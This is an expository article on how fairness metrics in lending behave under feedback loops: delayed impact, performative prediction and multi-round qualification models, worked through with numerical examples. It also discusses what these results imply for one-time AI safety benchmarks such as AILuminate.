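# Fairness metrics under feedback and what they imply for one-time AI safety benchmarks

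## One-time tests and systems that change what they measure

A fairness metric is a statistic that compares how a decision system treats different groups of people, such as the share of each group that receives a bank loan. Organisations use these metrics to check automated decisions, often before a system goes into service. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a bank that audits its credit-scoring models for unequal approval and error rates before deployment.

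Suppose such a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups, A and B, and approves 500 in each. The approval rates match, so the bank passes its audit. A year later, many of the same people apply again. Those who repaid now have higher credit scores and those who defaulted have lower ones, both because of the bank's loans. The audit result describes the population as it was before those loans changed it. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) proves that approving both groups at equal rates can even lower the average score of the group the rule is meant to protect.

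AI safety tests have much the same form. A tester gives a model a fixed set of prompts, scores the replies and publishes the result. Both kinds of test are snapshot tests, which measure a system at one moment on fixed data or fixed scenarios. Fairness researchers have worked out in some detail how a snapshot test can mislead when the system later changes the people it deals with. How far their findings apply to AI safety is a newer and less settled question.

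### Fairness metrics and threshold rules

A static fairness metric compares groups at one moment. If a bank approves 60% of applicants from group A and 45% from group B, the gap is 15 percentage points. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a survey by Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), reports that most approaches to algorithmic fairness rely on such metrics and often assume that the environment stays constant.

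Demographic parity requires the bank to accept each group at the same rate. The bank above meets it by accepting 500 of 1,000 applicants, or 50%, in each group. Equality of opportunity requires the acceptance rate among applicants who would repay to be the same in each group. Suppose 800 applicants in group A and 500 in group B would repay a loan, so the groups' qualification rates are 80% and 50%. Suppose also that 480 of the bank's 500 loans in group A, and 400 of its 500 in group B, go to applicants who would repay. The bank then accepts 60% of the applicants who would repay in A (480 of 800) and 80% of those in B (400 of 500), so its loans violate equality of opportunity even though they meet demographic parity.

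Liu and colleagues write both conditions in terms of a score x. Let π(x) be the share of a group that has score x, τ(x) the probability that the bank lends at that score, and ρ(x) the probability that a borrower with that score repays. Then, summing over all scores:

Acceptance rate = Σ π(x) τ(x)

Acceptance rate among those who would repay = Σ π(x) ρ(x) τ(x) / Σ π(x) ρ(x)

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, and equality of opportunity requires equal true positive rates. Both metrics describe applicants as they are on the day of the test, so neither depends on what happens to their scores after the decision.

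Banks in these models use a threshold rule, accepting everyone above a cut-off score and rejecting everyone below it. A bank with no fairness requirement sets the cut-off to maximize profit. If it earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, it breaks even when the chance of repayment is five in six, about 83%, so it sets the cut-off at the score where borrowers repay that often. A fairness requirement moves the cut-off, often to a different score for each group, which may face legal challenges. Considering only threshold rules limits the theory little, because Liu and colleagues showed that, for any given acceptance rate, a threshold rule gives the best result for both the bank and the group, provided that both gain more from lending at higher scores.

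In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the inputs it later receives. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) includes a simulation, run on American credit data, in which repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting removes 150. An applicant with 640 points who receives a loan therefore returns with either 715 or 490. At 490, the applicant no longer qualifies under the rule that granted the first loan.

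### Safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark is a standard set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare how safely AI models behave. Unlike a benchmark of ability, it involves a judgement about harm. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 such benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out that a more capable model may rate worse on safety because it can give dangerous help that an older model could not.

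AILuminate, from the industry nonprofit MLCommons, illustrates how the scoring works. The tester sends a chat system a prompt, such as "How do I make a bomb?" (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025), and records a single reply. A group of specialised language models then marks the reply as violating or not violating a written standard, and people rate a small percentage of the replies as a check. The official test draws on 12,000 private prompts, and MLCommons publishes another 12,000 for practice.

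The grade depends on how many violating replies a system gives compared with a reference, which combines the results of two of the safest small open models. A system is graded "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many violating replies as the reference, and "Very Good" if it gives fewer than half as many. To be graded "Excellent", it must give violating replies less than 0.1% of the time. In the first round of results, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "Very Good". *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a later benchmark, similarly gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a score of 0.89 and Mistral Large 0.17, where 1.00 is perfect.

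Using a single prompt and a single reply makes the test precise and the comparison between systems fair, but it also limits what the test can cover. The issues that Ghosh and colleagues say this version does not address include hazards that emerge over a long dialogue and the cumulative effects of repeated interactions.

### Risk before and after deployment

The idea that a prediction can change its own target is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any forecast with enough authority would change the economic activity it was meant to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the history from there in *Performative Prediction* and add modern cases. A video service that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A navigation service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it and fills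 it.

Performative prediction, a framework that Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues proposed in 2020, puts this into the language of statistics. Let θ stand for a system, let z be one case it has to deal with, and let ℓ(θ; z) be the loss, a number that is higher when the system handles the case worse. If D is a distribution of cases, the risk of the system on D is its average loss there:

Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D.

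Write D₀ for the distribution before deployment and D(θ) for the induced distribution, the one that exists after system θ has gone into use and has had its effects. There are then two risks to compare:

Snapshot risk = Risk(θ, D₀)

Deployed risk = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Deployed risk depends both on how the system handles cases and on how it changes which cases arise. Two systems that start with the same D₀ may therefore face quite different populations later, and their ranking can reverse.

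A small invented case shows how. A bank has 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are strong (90% would repay) and 500 are middling (80% would repay). As before, it earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default. System 1 lends only to strong applicants, and System 2 lends to both kinds. A middling borrower who repays becomes a strong one, anyone who defaults falls below both cut-offs, and people without a loan stay as they were. Profit here is just loss with the sign reversed:

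| | Profit on D₀ | Profit on D(θ) |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 200 | 180 |
| System 2 | 100 | 340 |

On the original applicants, System 1 outperforms System 2 by 100 units, because System 2 also lends to middling borrowers, and those loans lose the bank money overall. A year later, 50 of System 1's strong borrowers have defaulted, leaving it 450 to lend to. System 2 has 850 strong applicants, including 400 who were middling until they repaid its loans.

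Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the deployed risk into two parts, which in the present notation are:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D₀) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D₀)]

The equation is true by definition, but it separates two ways a system can do well. The system can perform well in current conditions, which makes the first term small, or it can push the population towards conditions that suit it, which makes the bracket small or negative. A snapshot test measures only the first term, which is sufficient if the system has no effect on its cases, because the bracket is then zero. The framework also measures how strongly the population responds to the system. A population is ε-sensitive if the induced distribution moves by at most ε for each unit of change in the system's parameters, and ε = 0 is the static case.

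In this example, repeating the audit after a year would not help the bank. Once System 1 has been running, its population consists of 450 strong applicants, 500 middling ones and 50 who have defaulted. On those people System 1 earns 180 and System 2 would earn 80, so the bank would choose System 1 again. A system is performatively stable if it is the best available on the data it has produced, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers. The bank can discover that System 2 would have done better only by trying it or by using a good model of how loans change borrowers.

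Such reversals also occur with more realistic numbers. Valdrighi and colleagues used credit scores and repayment rates for white and Black Americans to simulate 500,000 applicants under a range of lending policies. Each policy was the best available on the old data for a given weight on fairness, measured by how often the bank rejected the worse-off group. When a repaid loan raised a score by 75 points, every policy with a fairness weight below about 0.19 was worse after deployment than some fairer policy, which was at least as good for both the bank and the worse-off group and strictly better for one of them. With a gain of 150 points, the threshold rose to about 0.27.

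However, the result depends on how the bank measures fairness. Under a measure that equalises rejection rates, and so also raises the cut-off for white applicants, the bank did best after deployment by giving fairness no weight.

In another simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues set the gain from repayment to zero, so that scores could only fall, and judged the bank by its accuracy. Policies that lent to more Black applicants then looked better after deployment, even though those applicants' average chance of repaying fell, because their defaults had pushed them below the cut-off, where the bank could reject them correctly. Deployed risk corrects the choice of test cases by measuring a system on the population it induces, but it still leaves out harm to people if the loss does not include it.

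### Induced shift and ordinary shift

Populations also change for reasons unrelated to the system under test. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was built on and the data it is later used on. A recession that puts borrowers out of work causes a distribution shift that would have happened without the system. Performative prediction deals only with the shift that deployment causes.

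Separating a system's effect from changes that would have happened anyway requires a comparison. Suppose 85% of applicants in a region would repay a loan when the bank introduces a new lending system, and 78% would a year later. In a similar region where the bank kept its old system, the figure falls from 85% to 81%. If the regions are otherwise alike, four points of the seven-point drop would have happened anyway, and the new system accounts for the other three.

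The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Newer test data can deal with much ordinary shift. *AIR-BENCH Live* does this for safety testing by generating new prompts as governments write new rules on AI, replacing what it describes as a static snapshot from 2024. But its prompts do not depend on what a model has done to its users. No sample from D(θ) exists before θ is in use, and each candidate system has its own D(θ).

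The basic framework assumes that the same system always induces the same distribution, whenever and however often someone deploys it. It therefore cannot represent effects that build up over the years, a limit that will matter for slow harms. Researchers have proposed extensions that drop this assumption. Over long periods, background economic changes may also come to outweigh the effect of the decisions, which Liu and colleagues give as a reason for modelling a single round of lending.

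For a chat model, D₀ is the benchmark's set of prompts, the loss is 1 for a violating reply and 0 otherwise, and the snapshot risk is the share of violating replies. D(θ) is the set of conversations people have with the model once they have adapted to it. The difference between the two is already well known. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that benchmarks miss risks in new domains and novel tasks because test conditions differ from real use. But this difference alone is not evidence of feedback, because a prompt set can be unrepresentative from the first day.

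Better sampling can reduce some of this mismatch. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes conversations people had with an earlier model, keeps the opening turns and has a new model write the next reply. This gave informative estimates of how often the new model would misbehave after release. The people in those conversations were responding to the earlier model, so the test cases come from the distribution that the old system induced. The method's success despite this suggests that the bracketed term may be small from one release to the next, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour that show up in a single reply.

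Larger effects, if they exist, would have to come from users who change their habits over months, from AI agents (models that take actions over many steps, using tools or communicating with others) that respond to one another, or from gradual changes in institutions and public life. Lending models can describe feedback with a simple rule in which a credit score rises by a set number of points after a repayment and falls by a set number after a default. Such a rule is much harder to write for these other processes. The question is whether the gap between snapshot risk and deployed risk that fairness researchers have demonstrated in lending models also affects AI safety tests, and whether it is ever wide enough to change which systems should pass.

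## How equal lending rates can lower a group's credit scores

Liu and colleagues derived their result on equal approval rates from a model in which a bank lends once and each group's average credit score then rises or falls. They modeled a single round partly because designers usually know when they will next evaluate and perhaps replace such a system. The effects can differ when the bank lends repeatedly.

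### The one-step model

Each group has a score distribution π(x), and τ(x) and ρ(x) are again the chances of lending and of repayment at score x. To these the model adds the bank's expected utility from a loan, u(x), and the expected change in the borrower's own score, Δ(x):

u(x) = u₊ ρ(x) + u₋ (1 − ρ(x))

Δ(x) = c₊ ρ(x) + c₋ (1 − ρ(x))

Here u₊ is the profit on a repaid loan and u₋, a negative number, is the loss on a default. In the same way, c₊ is the number of points a borrower gains by repaying and c₋ the (negative) change after a default. The mean change in a group's score is then:

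Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

People who get no loan add nothing to this sum, because their scores stay the same on average in the model. The bank's total utility sums u(x) over all its loans, so a larger group has more weight in the total. Δμ is an average within one group, so group size does not appear in it.

In an invented example, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting removes 150. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and now loses 4 on a default. Group A, the protected group, makes up 18% of the population, and group B makes up the other 82%.

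| | Share of group | Chance of repaying | Expected score change per loan | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong | 20% | 0.9 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| A, middling | 30% | 0.7 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| A, weak | 50% | 0.3 | −82.5 | −2.5 |
| B, strong | 70% | 0.95 | +63.75 | +0.75 |
| B, weak | 30% | 0.5 | −37.5 | −1.5 |

With these numbers, a loan raises the borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two in three, but the bank profits only if the chance is above 80%. Group A's middling applicants fall between these thresholds, so lending to them would raise their scores on average but lose the bank money.

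### The outcome curve

A bank with a threshold rule accepts the highest scores first, so as it accepts more of group A, it reaches applicants with lower scores. Liu and colleagues plot the group's mean change against its acceptance rate and call this the outcome curve. The curve's slope at any point is Δ(x) for the next applicant the bank would accept. Since Δ(x) falls as the bank moves down the scores, the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases.

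In group A, the curve starts at zero, climbs steeply to +10.5 when the bank accepts 20% of the group, and then rises slowly to its peak of +12.75 at 50%. Beyond 50%, every additional loan goes to a weak applicant, so the curve drops quickly. It falls back to +10.5 at about 53%, crosses zero at about 65%, and reaches −28.5 if the bank accepts everyone.

Liu and colleagues use the term active harm for any policy that lowers the group's average score, and improvement for any policy that raises it. Relative harm means the group does worse than it would under a profit-maximising bank. In this example, such a bank accepts 20% of group A, as shown below. Acceptance rates between 20% and 53% are therefore better for the group than profit maximisation. Rates between 53% and 65% cause relative harm, although the average score still rises, and rates above 65% cause active harm. Rates below 20% also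 cause relative harm, because the bank turns away people who would have gained.

### Why profit maximisation causes no active harm

A bank with no fairness requirement lends wherever u(x) is positive. In the example, it accepts the strong applicants, who make up 20% of group A and 70% of group B. Group A's mean credit score rises by 0.2 × 52.5 = 10.5 points.

The positive result follows from Liu and colleagues' assumption that the bank is stricter than the borrower's own interests require, so that Δ(x) > 0 whenever u(x) > 0. In the linear form above, this means that the bank's ratio of loss to profit must exceed the borrower's ratio of points lost to points gained. Here the ratios are 4 and 2. The reasoning is that a bank loses the whole sum it lent when a borrower defaults, but earns only the interest when a borrower repays. Under this assumption, every loan that a profit-maximising bank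 makes has a positive expected effect on the borrower's score, so the sum of those effects cannot be negative.

The assumption fits ordinary bank loans better than some other kinds of credit. A lender that charges very high interest rates may earn as much on a repaid loan as it loses on a default, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 50%. The guarantee does not hold for this lender, because lending to a borrower with a 60% chance of repaying brings it an expected profit of 0.2 units but lowers the borrower's credit score by 15 points on average.

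The guarantee is modest even where it holds. Under profit maximisation, both groups' average scores improve, but group B's rises by 44.6 points and the gap between the groups widens by 34 points. Liu and colleagues note that the harm of denied opportunity appears in their model as a growing difference between groups.

### How demographic parity lowers scores

Demographic parity requires the bank to choose one acceptance rate for both groups. To find the most profitable rate, suppose the bank raises it step by step. Up to 20%, the bank earns money on both groups. Between 20% and 50%, it loses 0.5 units on each extra loan in group A but earns 0.75 on each extra loan in group B, which is more than four times as large. Between 50% and 70%, the loss on each extra loan in group A grows to 2.5. Weighted by group size, the bank still comes out ahead:

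0.82 × 0.75 − 0.18 × 2.5 = 0.615 − 0.45 = +0.165

Above 70% it would lose money on both groups, so it stops there. It now lends to all of group A's strong and middling applicants, and to weak applicants who make up another 20% of the group. The mean change in group A is:

0.2 × 52.5 + 0.3 × 7.5 + 0.2 × (−82.5) = 10.5 + 2.25 − 16.5 = −3.75

If group A has 1,000 members, the bank lends to 200 weak applicants. Of these borrowers, 60 repay and gain 75 points each, while 140 default and lose 150 each. Together they have a net loss of 16,500 points, which is more than the 12,750 points that the other 500 borrowers gain.

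Accepting 50% of each group would have satisfied demographic parity and helped group A, but the bank would have earned 298.5 units for every 1,000 people in the population, compared with 331.5 at a rate of 70%. Demographic parity requires the two acceptance rates to be equal but lets the bank choose the rate, and the bank has no reason to choose the one that is best for group A.

The harm also depends on group A being small. If g is its share of the population, the bank goes on lending to weak applicants in group A as long as 2.5g is less than 0.75(1 − g), or in other words as long as g is below about 23%. Liu and colleagues derive the cut-off in general:

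g₀ = 1 / (1 − u_A / u_B)

Here u_A (negative) and u_B (positive) are the expected profits on the next applicant in each group. When group A is smaller than g₀, the bank would rather lose money on a few people than give up profitable loans to many. If group A made up 30% of the population instead of 18%, the same bank under the same rule would accept 50% of each group, and group A's average score would rise by 12.75 points.

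A milder version of the rule can also reverse the result. A regulator might charge the bank for any gap in acceptance rates instead of forbidding it. Liu and colleagues show that as this charge grows, the bank's policy moves gradually from maximising profit to full parity. In the example, raising group A's acceptance rate by one percentage point means 1.8 more loans per 1,000 people in the population, which cost the bank 0.9 units if the borrowers are middling and 4.5 if they are weak. A charge of between 0.9 and 4.5 units per percentage point therefore brings the bank to 50% in group A, the best rate for the group. A higher charge pushes it to 70%, where the group loses.

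### Equality of opportunity

Equality of opportunity requires a bank to accept the same share of would-be repayers in each group. These people make up 54% of group A and 81.5% of group B. A profit-maximising bank accepts a third of them in group A and 82% in group B. The cheapest way to equalise these shares is to raise the overall acceptance rate in group A to 50% and lower it in group B to 62%, which gives 72% of would-be repayers a loan in each group. Raising group A's rate further would mean lending to weak applicants. Only three in ten of them repay, so each such loan would cost the bank a good deal and do little to close the gap.

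| | A accepted | B accepted | Mean change in A | Mean change in B | Profit per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximisation | 20% | 70% | +10.5 | +44.6 | 448.5 |
| Demographic parity | 70% | 70% | −3.75 | +44.6 | 331.5 |
| Equality of opportunity | 50% | 62% | +12.75 | +39.5 | 372.0 |

In this example, equality of opportunity takes group A exactly to the peak of its outcome curve only because of the numbers chosen. Liu and colleagues found settings in which equality of opportunity harms the group and demographic parity helps it, and others in which the reverse is true. They conclude that there is no general rule for which gives better outcomes, but they identify one family of cases that favours equality of opportunity. In these cases, the two groups' score distributions have the same shape, with group A's shifted downwards, repayment rises linearly with the score, and lending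 to everyone above group A's average score would raise the group's scores. Equality of opportunity then improves group A's scores wherever demographic parity does, and for some group sizes it improves them where demographic parity would lower them.

A bank can also end up lending less to the protected group under equality of opportunity than it would with no fairness rule at all. A small case, adapted from one that Liu and colleagues construct, shows how. The bank and the score changes are the same as before, but the groups are different:

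- In group A, 80% have a 0.9 chance of repaying and 20% have a 0.1 chance.
- In group B, 90% have a 0.9 chance of repaying and 10% have a 0.6 chance.

A profit-maximising bank accepts 97% of the people in group A who would repay, but only 93% of those in group B. Group A still looks like the one in need of protection, because the bank accepts 80% of group A overall and 90% of group B. The shares differ because hardly anyone the bank rejects in group A would have repaid, while many of those it rejects in group B would have. If the bank has to equalise the shares of would-be repayers it accepts, it loses the least profit by rejecting some strong applicants in group A. Group A's acceptance rate then falls from 80% to about 77%, and its mean credit score change falls from +42 to about +40.

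Relative harm from too little lending comes from large inequality within group A. Liu and colleagues prove that it can happen even when a smaller share of group A than of group B scores above any given level. Demographic parity cannot cause this harm if the bank would otherwise have accepted a smaller share of A than of B.

### The credit-score simulation

Liu and colleagues tested whether these effects arise with realistic populations by running the model on a sample of 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. They estimated separate score distributions and repayment rates for white and Black Americans, counting people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They set the population split at 82% white and 18% Black, based on national demographic data. A repayment added 75 points and a default removed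 150, as in the worked example.

They then compared two banks. One loses 4 units on a default for every unit it earns on a repaid loan. Under demographic parity, this bank lent to so many Black applicants that their average score fell. Their average score did not fall under equality of opportunity or profit maximisation, which changed it by similar amounts. The other bank loses 10 units on a default for every unit it earns on a repaid loan, so it lends only to people with at least a 91% chance of repaying. Neither fairness rule caused active harm at this bank.

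The same thing happens in the worked example. With a ratio of 10, a profit-maximising bank lends to nobody in group A, because even the strong applicants are too risky for it. Demographic parity makes it accept 20% of each group, and group A's mean score change rises from zero to +10.5. An auditor who checked only that acceptance rates were equal would pass both banks, although one lowers the group's average score and the other raises it.

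The simulation's score distributions and repayment rates come from data, but the modellers chose the 75- and 150-point score changes, and the result is sensitive to them. Valdrighi and colleagues also tried a 150-point gain, which represents something like a programme for first-time borrowers. In the worked example, that larger gain alone would change demographic parity's effect on group A from −3.75 to +30, better than the +24 the group would get from profit maximisation.

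A smaller protected group also gives a bank more reason to over-lend under demographic parity. Valdrighi and colleagues set Black applicants at 12% of the population, which is their share of the Black and white people in the data, while Liu and colleagues use 18%. The simulation is good evidence that the harmful case can arise with realistic score distributions, but it does not show that any actual parity rule has lowered a group's scores.

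### The cost of rejection

The model treats rejection as harmless. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refused application can lower a credit score, but they regard the effect as small compared with that of a default. Their framework can include it. If Δₙ(x) is the expected change for a person the bank rejects, the mean change becomes:

Δμ = Σ π(x) [τ(x) Δ(x) + (1 − τ(x)) Δₙ(x)]

They report that their results still hold if a loan's advantage over a rejection grows with the score and if profit maximisation does not lower the group's average. In the worked example, the second condition fails once a rejection lowers a score by more than about 13 points. Valdrighi and colleagues use a penalty of 50 points in their main simulations. With that penalty, group A's average score in the example falls by 29.5 points under profit maximisation, 18.75 under demographic parity and 12.25 under equality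 of opportunity. Profit maximisation, which rejects the most people, lowers the average more than demographic parity does once the penalty exceeds 28.5 points.

The harm of being refused a loan depends partly on which outcomes are counted, and a credit score leaves out most of what a person might do with the money, such as start a business or train for a better job. In *The Long Arc of Fairness*, a paper on the ethics of fairness metrics, Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) accept that demographic parity can leave some borrowers worse off than if they had been refused, for example when a bank lends to men and women at equal rates although women earn less on average. But they expect an opportunity to benefit people more often than not. They also warn that a bank that lends only to the wealthy may predict repayment very accurately while keeping poorer families from making investments that would have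 left them better off.

Many of Liu and colleagues' results still hold if Δμ stands for a change in well-being rather than in credit scores. But well-being has no measure as convenient as a credit score, and the choice of measure can change which policy looks harmful.

### Errors in the scores

So far we have assumed that the bank knows each applicant's true chance of repaying. If it systematically underestimates the protected group's chances, the case for fairness rules is stronger. Liu and colleagues prove that such a bank lends less to the group than it would with accurate estimates, under both profit maximisation and demographic parity, and also under equality of opportunity if the errors meet a further condition. This makes over-lending less likely and leaves more wrongly rejected applicants who could get loans under a fairness rule.

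Suppose the bank in the worked example underestimates the repayment chance of everyone in group A by 0.2, so that it sees chances of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 instead of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. A profit-maximising bank would lend to nobody in the group, and the group's average score would not change. Under demographic parity, the bank would still lend to the applicants it rates at 0.7 and 0.5, because it wants to keep lending to group B. It would reject those it rates at 0.1, because lending to them now looks too costly. The common acceptance rate would be 50%, and since the borrowers repay at their true rates, group A's average score would rise by 12.75 points. When the bank's information was perfect, the same rule lowered the average by 3.75 points.

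Overestimating a group's ability to repay has the opposite effect. If the bank believed that weak applicants in group A had a 0.4 chance of repaying instead of 0.3, demographic parity would cause active harm for any group smaller than about 27% of the population, rather than 23%. The argument for parity under measurement error therefore depends on evidence that the scores understate the group's ability to repay.

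### Optimising the outcome directly

A bank that can predict how loans will change people's scores does not need a fairness metric as a proxy for those changes. Liu and colleagues propose that it maximise Δμ for the protected group while giving up no more than a set amount of profit. The solution is again a threshold rule. The bank lends until it reaches the peak of the outcome curve or has given up the set amount of profit.

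In the worked example, the bank would accept 50% of group A and leave its lending to group B unchanged. Group A's average score would rise by 12.75 points, the same gain as under equality of opportunity. Per 1,000 people, the bank would give up 27 of its 448.5 units of profit, compared with 76.5 under equality of opportunity and 117 under demographic parity. If it were allowed to give up only 13.5 units, it would accept 35% of group A, and the group's average score would rise by about 11.6 points.

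A bank that followed this policy would fail a demographic parity audit because it would accept 50% of one group and 70% of the other. The gap in average scores would still widen, by 32 points. The method improves the protected group's position as much as lending can in one round, but it isn't designed to make the groups equal.

Some of these extra loans may eventually pay for themselves, as loans to middling borrowers did in the earlier comparison of two lending systems. Valdrighi and colleagues find that a bank lowers its later losses by accepting a few applicants just below its break-even point, whenever repaying a loan makes a borrower more likely to repay again.

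Valdrighi and colleagues found that, with the usual gain of 75 points, this reasoning supported lowering the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580. The bank benefits if repayment improves a borrower's prospects at all, but borrowers near the cut-off benefit on average only if the bank's break-even point is higher than their own, as it is here (80% against 67%).

All of this depends on accurate predictions. The bank has to estimate how a loan would affect people it has so far rejected, and it has never seen whether they would repay. An error in the estimated score changes can be just as damaging. If a default lowers a score by 200 points instead of 150, a loan to a middling applicant in group A lowers the expected score by 7.5 points instead of raising it by 7.5. The bank would then be giving up profit to make loans that leave the group worse off.

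*Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) addresses part of this problem with policies that combine a predicted profit and a predicted welfare effect for each person. It shows that the resulting error is no larger than a weighted sum of the errors in the two predictions. In the worked example, a bank that valued each point of a borrower's score at more than about 0.07 units of profit would accept group A's middling applicants and still reject the weak ones. According to the paper, this approach moves much of the difficulty into defining and predicting welfare, on which academics and policymakers disagree.

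A recent simulation over many rounds also supports targeting outcomes. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) trained one automated lender to narrow the wealth gap between two groups and another to satisfy equality of opportunity. The first closed the gap and kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit. The second met its fairness rule early, then behaved much like an ordinary profit-maximising lender, leaving 15% to 26% of each group without a loan throughout. But borrowers in this simulation lose no wealth when they default, so over-lending cannot make them poorer. The simulation therefore leaves out the harm that demographic parity causes in the one-step model.

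## What repeated decisions do to group equality

The one-step model follows a group's average score through a single round of lending. When a bank keeps lending under the same rule, each round starts with the population produced by the previous one, so an early effect can grow, fade or reverse. Researchers who model many rounds usually ask whether two groups end up with equal qualification rates.

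### A model of many rounds

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, treat each person as either qualified, meaning that the person would repay a loan, or unqualified. The bank cannot observe this directly. It sees a score, which tends to be higher for qualified people, and accepts everyone above a cut-off. A person's status may then change before the next round. Four probabilities describe the change, each giving the chance of being qualified next time:

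- T₁₁ for a qualified person whom the bank accepts
- T₁₀ for a qualified person whom it refuses
- T₀₁ for an unqualified person whom it accepts
- T₀₀ for an unqualified person whom it refuses

Suppose the bank accepts a share a₁ of a group's qualified members and a share a₀ of its unqualified members. The share of qualified people who stay qualified (s) and the share of unqualified people who become qualified (r) are then:

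s = a₁T₁₁ + (1 − a₁)T₁₀

r = a₀T₀₁ + (1 − a₀)T₀₀

If α is the group's qualification rate now, its rate in the next round is:

α(next) = α s + (1 − α) r

The group is at equilibrium when this rate stops changing, which happens when as many people lose their qualification as gain it. At that point, α = r / (r + 1 − s).

However, both s and r depend on α. As a group's qualification rate rises, applicants with any given score are more likely to repay, so the bank lowers its cut-off and accepts more people. Under a fairness rule, each group's cut-off also depends on the other group's qualification rate. Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the cut-offs change smoothly with these rates. They compare fairness rules in cases with exactly one equilibrium, which is guaranteed if decisions have only a limited influence on later qualifications.

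### Acceptance as help and as lost motivation

Acceptance can raise or lower a person's chance of being qualified next time. A loan may give a borrower resources or experience that make later repayment more likely, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. But a person who gets the loan anyway may stop making the effort that repayment requires, which they call the "lack of motivation" effect.

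An invented example shows why the difference matters. A bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 1 on a default, so it breaks even at a 50% chance of repayment. In both groups, qualified people are split evenly between high and middle scores, and unqualified people are split evenly between middle and low scores. Middle scores are therefore equally common among qualified and unqualified people, so a middle scorer's chance of repaying equals the group's qualification rate. With no fairness rule, the bank accepts all high scorers, but it accepts middle scorers only in a group where at least half the members are qualified.

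Group A makes up 80% of the population and group B the other 20%. The groups respond to decisions differently:

| Chance of being qualified next time | Qualified, accepted | Qualified, refused | Unqualified, accepted | Unqualified, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Group B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Here acceptance adds 0.2 to everyone's chance, and the chance for members of group A is 0.2 higher whatever the bank decides, perhaps because they have more savings. Swapping the accepted and refused columns would make acceptance subtract 0.2, turning this into a case of lost motivation.

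In the leg-up version, without a fairness rule, the bank refuses middle scorers in group B. Half of B's qualified members get loans, so s = 0.6, and none of its unqualified members do, so r = 0.1. The group's qualification rate settles at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. To satisfy equality of opportunity, the bank has to treat middle scorers the same in both groups. Because group A is large and mostly qualified, the bank accepts middle scorers from both. In group B, s rises to 0.7 and r to 0.2, and the qualification rate climbs from 20% to 30%, then 35%, and eventually 40%.

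| | A qualified | B qualified | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up, no fairness rule | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| Leg-up, equality of opportunity | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| Leg-up, demographic parity | 80% | 47% | 33 |
| Lost motivation, no fairness rule | 57% | 43% | 14 |
| Lost motivation, equality of opportunity | 57% | 29% | 29 |
| Lost motivation, demographic parity | 62% | 29% | 33 |

In the lost-motivation version, the extra loans to group B lower its qualification rate, and the gap between the groups doubles under equality of opportunity. Demographic parity widens the gap further because the bank equalises acceptance rates partly by refusing some middle scorers in group A, and in this version refusals make people more likely to qualify.

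Zhang and colleagues prove that when two groups' scores mean the same thing but their members respond differently, equality of opportunity and demographic parity never widen the gap under the leg-up effect and never narrow it under lost motivation. The disadvantaged group stays behind in both cases. They also computed equilibria for randomly generated response probabilities. In one case with the leg-up effect, the gap was 61 points with no rule, 49 under equality of opportunity and 36 under demographic parity. In one case with lost motivation, it was 18 points with no rule, 21 under equality of opportunity and 28 under demographic parity.

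Cut-offs cannot always equalise groups that respond differently. In the leg-up version of the example, the bank could equalise the groups only by refusing everyone in A and accepting everyone in B, which would bring both to 50%. If the groups' responses differed any more than this, no pair of cut-offs would work. Zhang and colleagues therefore also consider changing the responses, and prove that raising any of the four probabilities raises a group's equilibrium rate. If a support programme raised the chance that unqualified people in group B become qualified after the bank refuses them from 0.1 to 0.2, the group would settle at 33% instead of 20%, without any fairness rule.

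### Groups whose scores mean different things

A fairness rule can also make groups unequal when they would have been equal without it. Suppose two groups of equal size both settle at a 60% qualification rate when the bank has no fairness rule. Group A's scores are distributed as before, so the bank accepts its high and middle scorers, who include all of its qualified members. In group B, 80% of qualified people have a high score and 80% of unqualified people have a middle one. Middle scorers in B are therefore a bad risk, so the bank accepts only B's high scorers, who include 80% of its qualified members.

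Equality of opportunity forbids this difference between 100% and 80%. Lending to B's middle scorers would be expensive, so the bank refuses two in five of A's middle scorers. If acceptance again adds 0.2 to a person's chance of being qualified, s in group A falls from 0.8 to 0.76 and r from 0.3 to 0.26. Group A's qualification rate falls from 60% to 52%, while B's stays at 60%.

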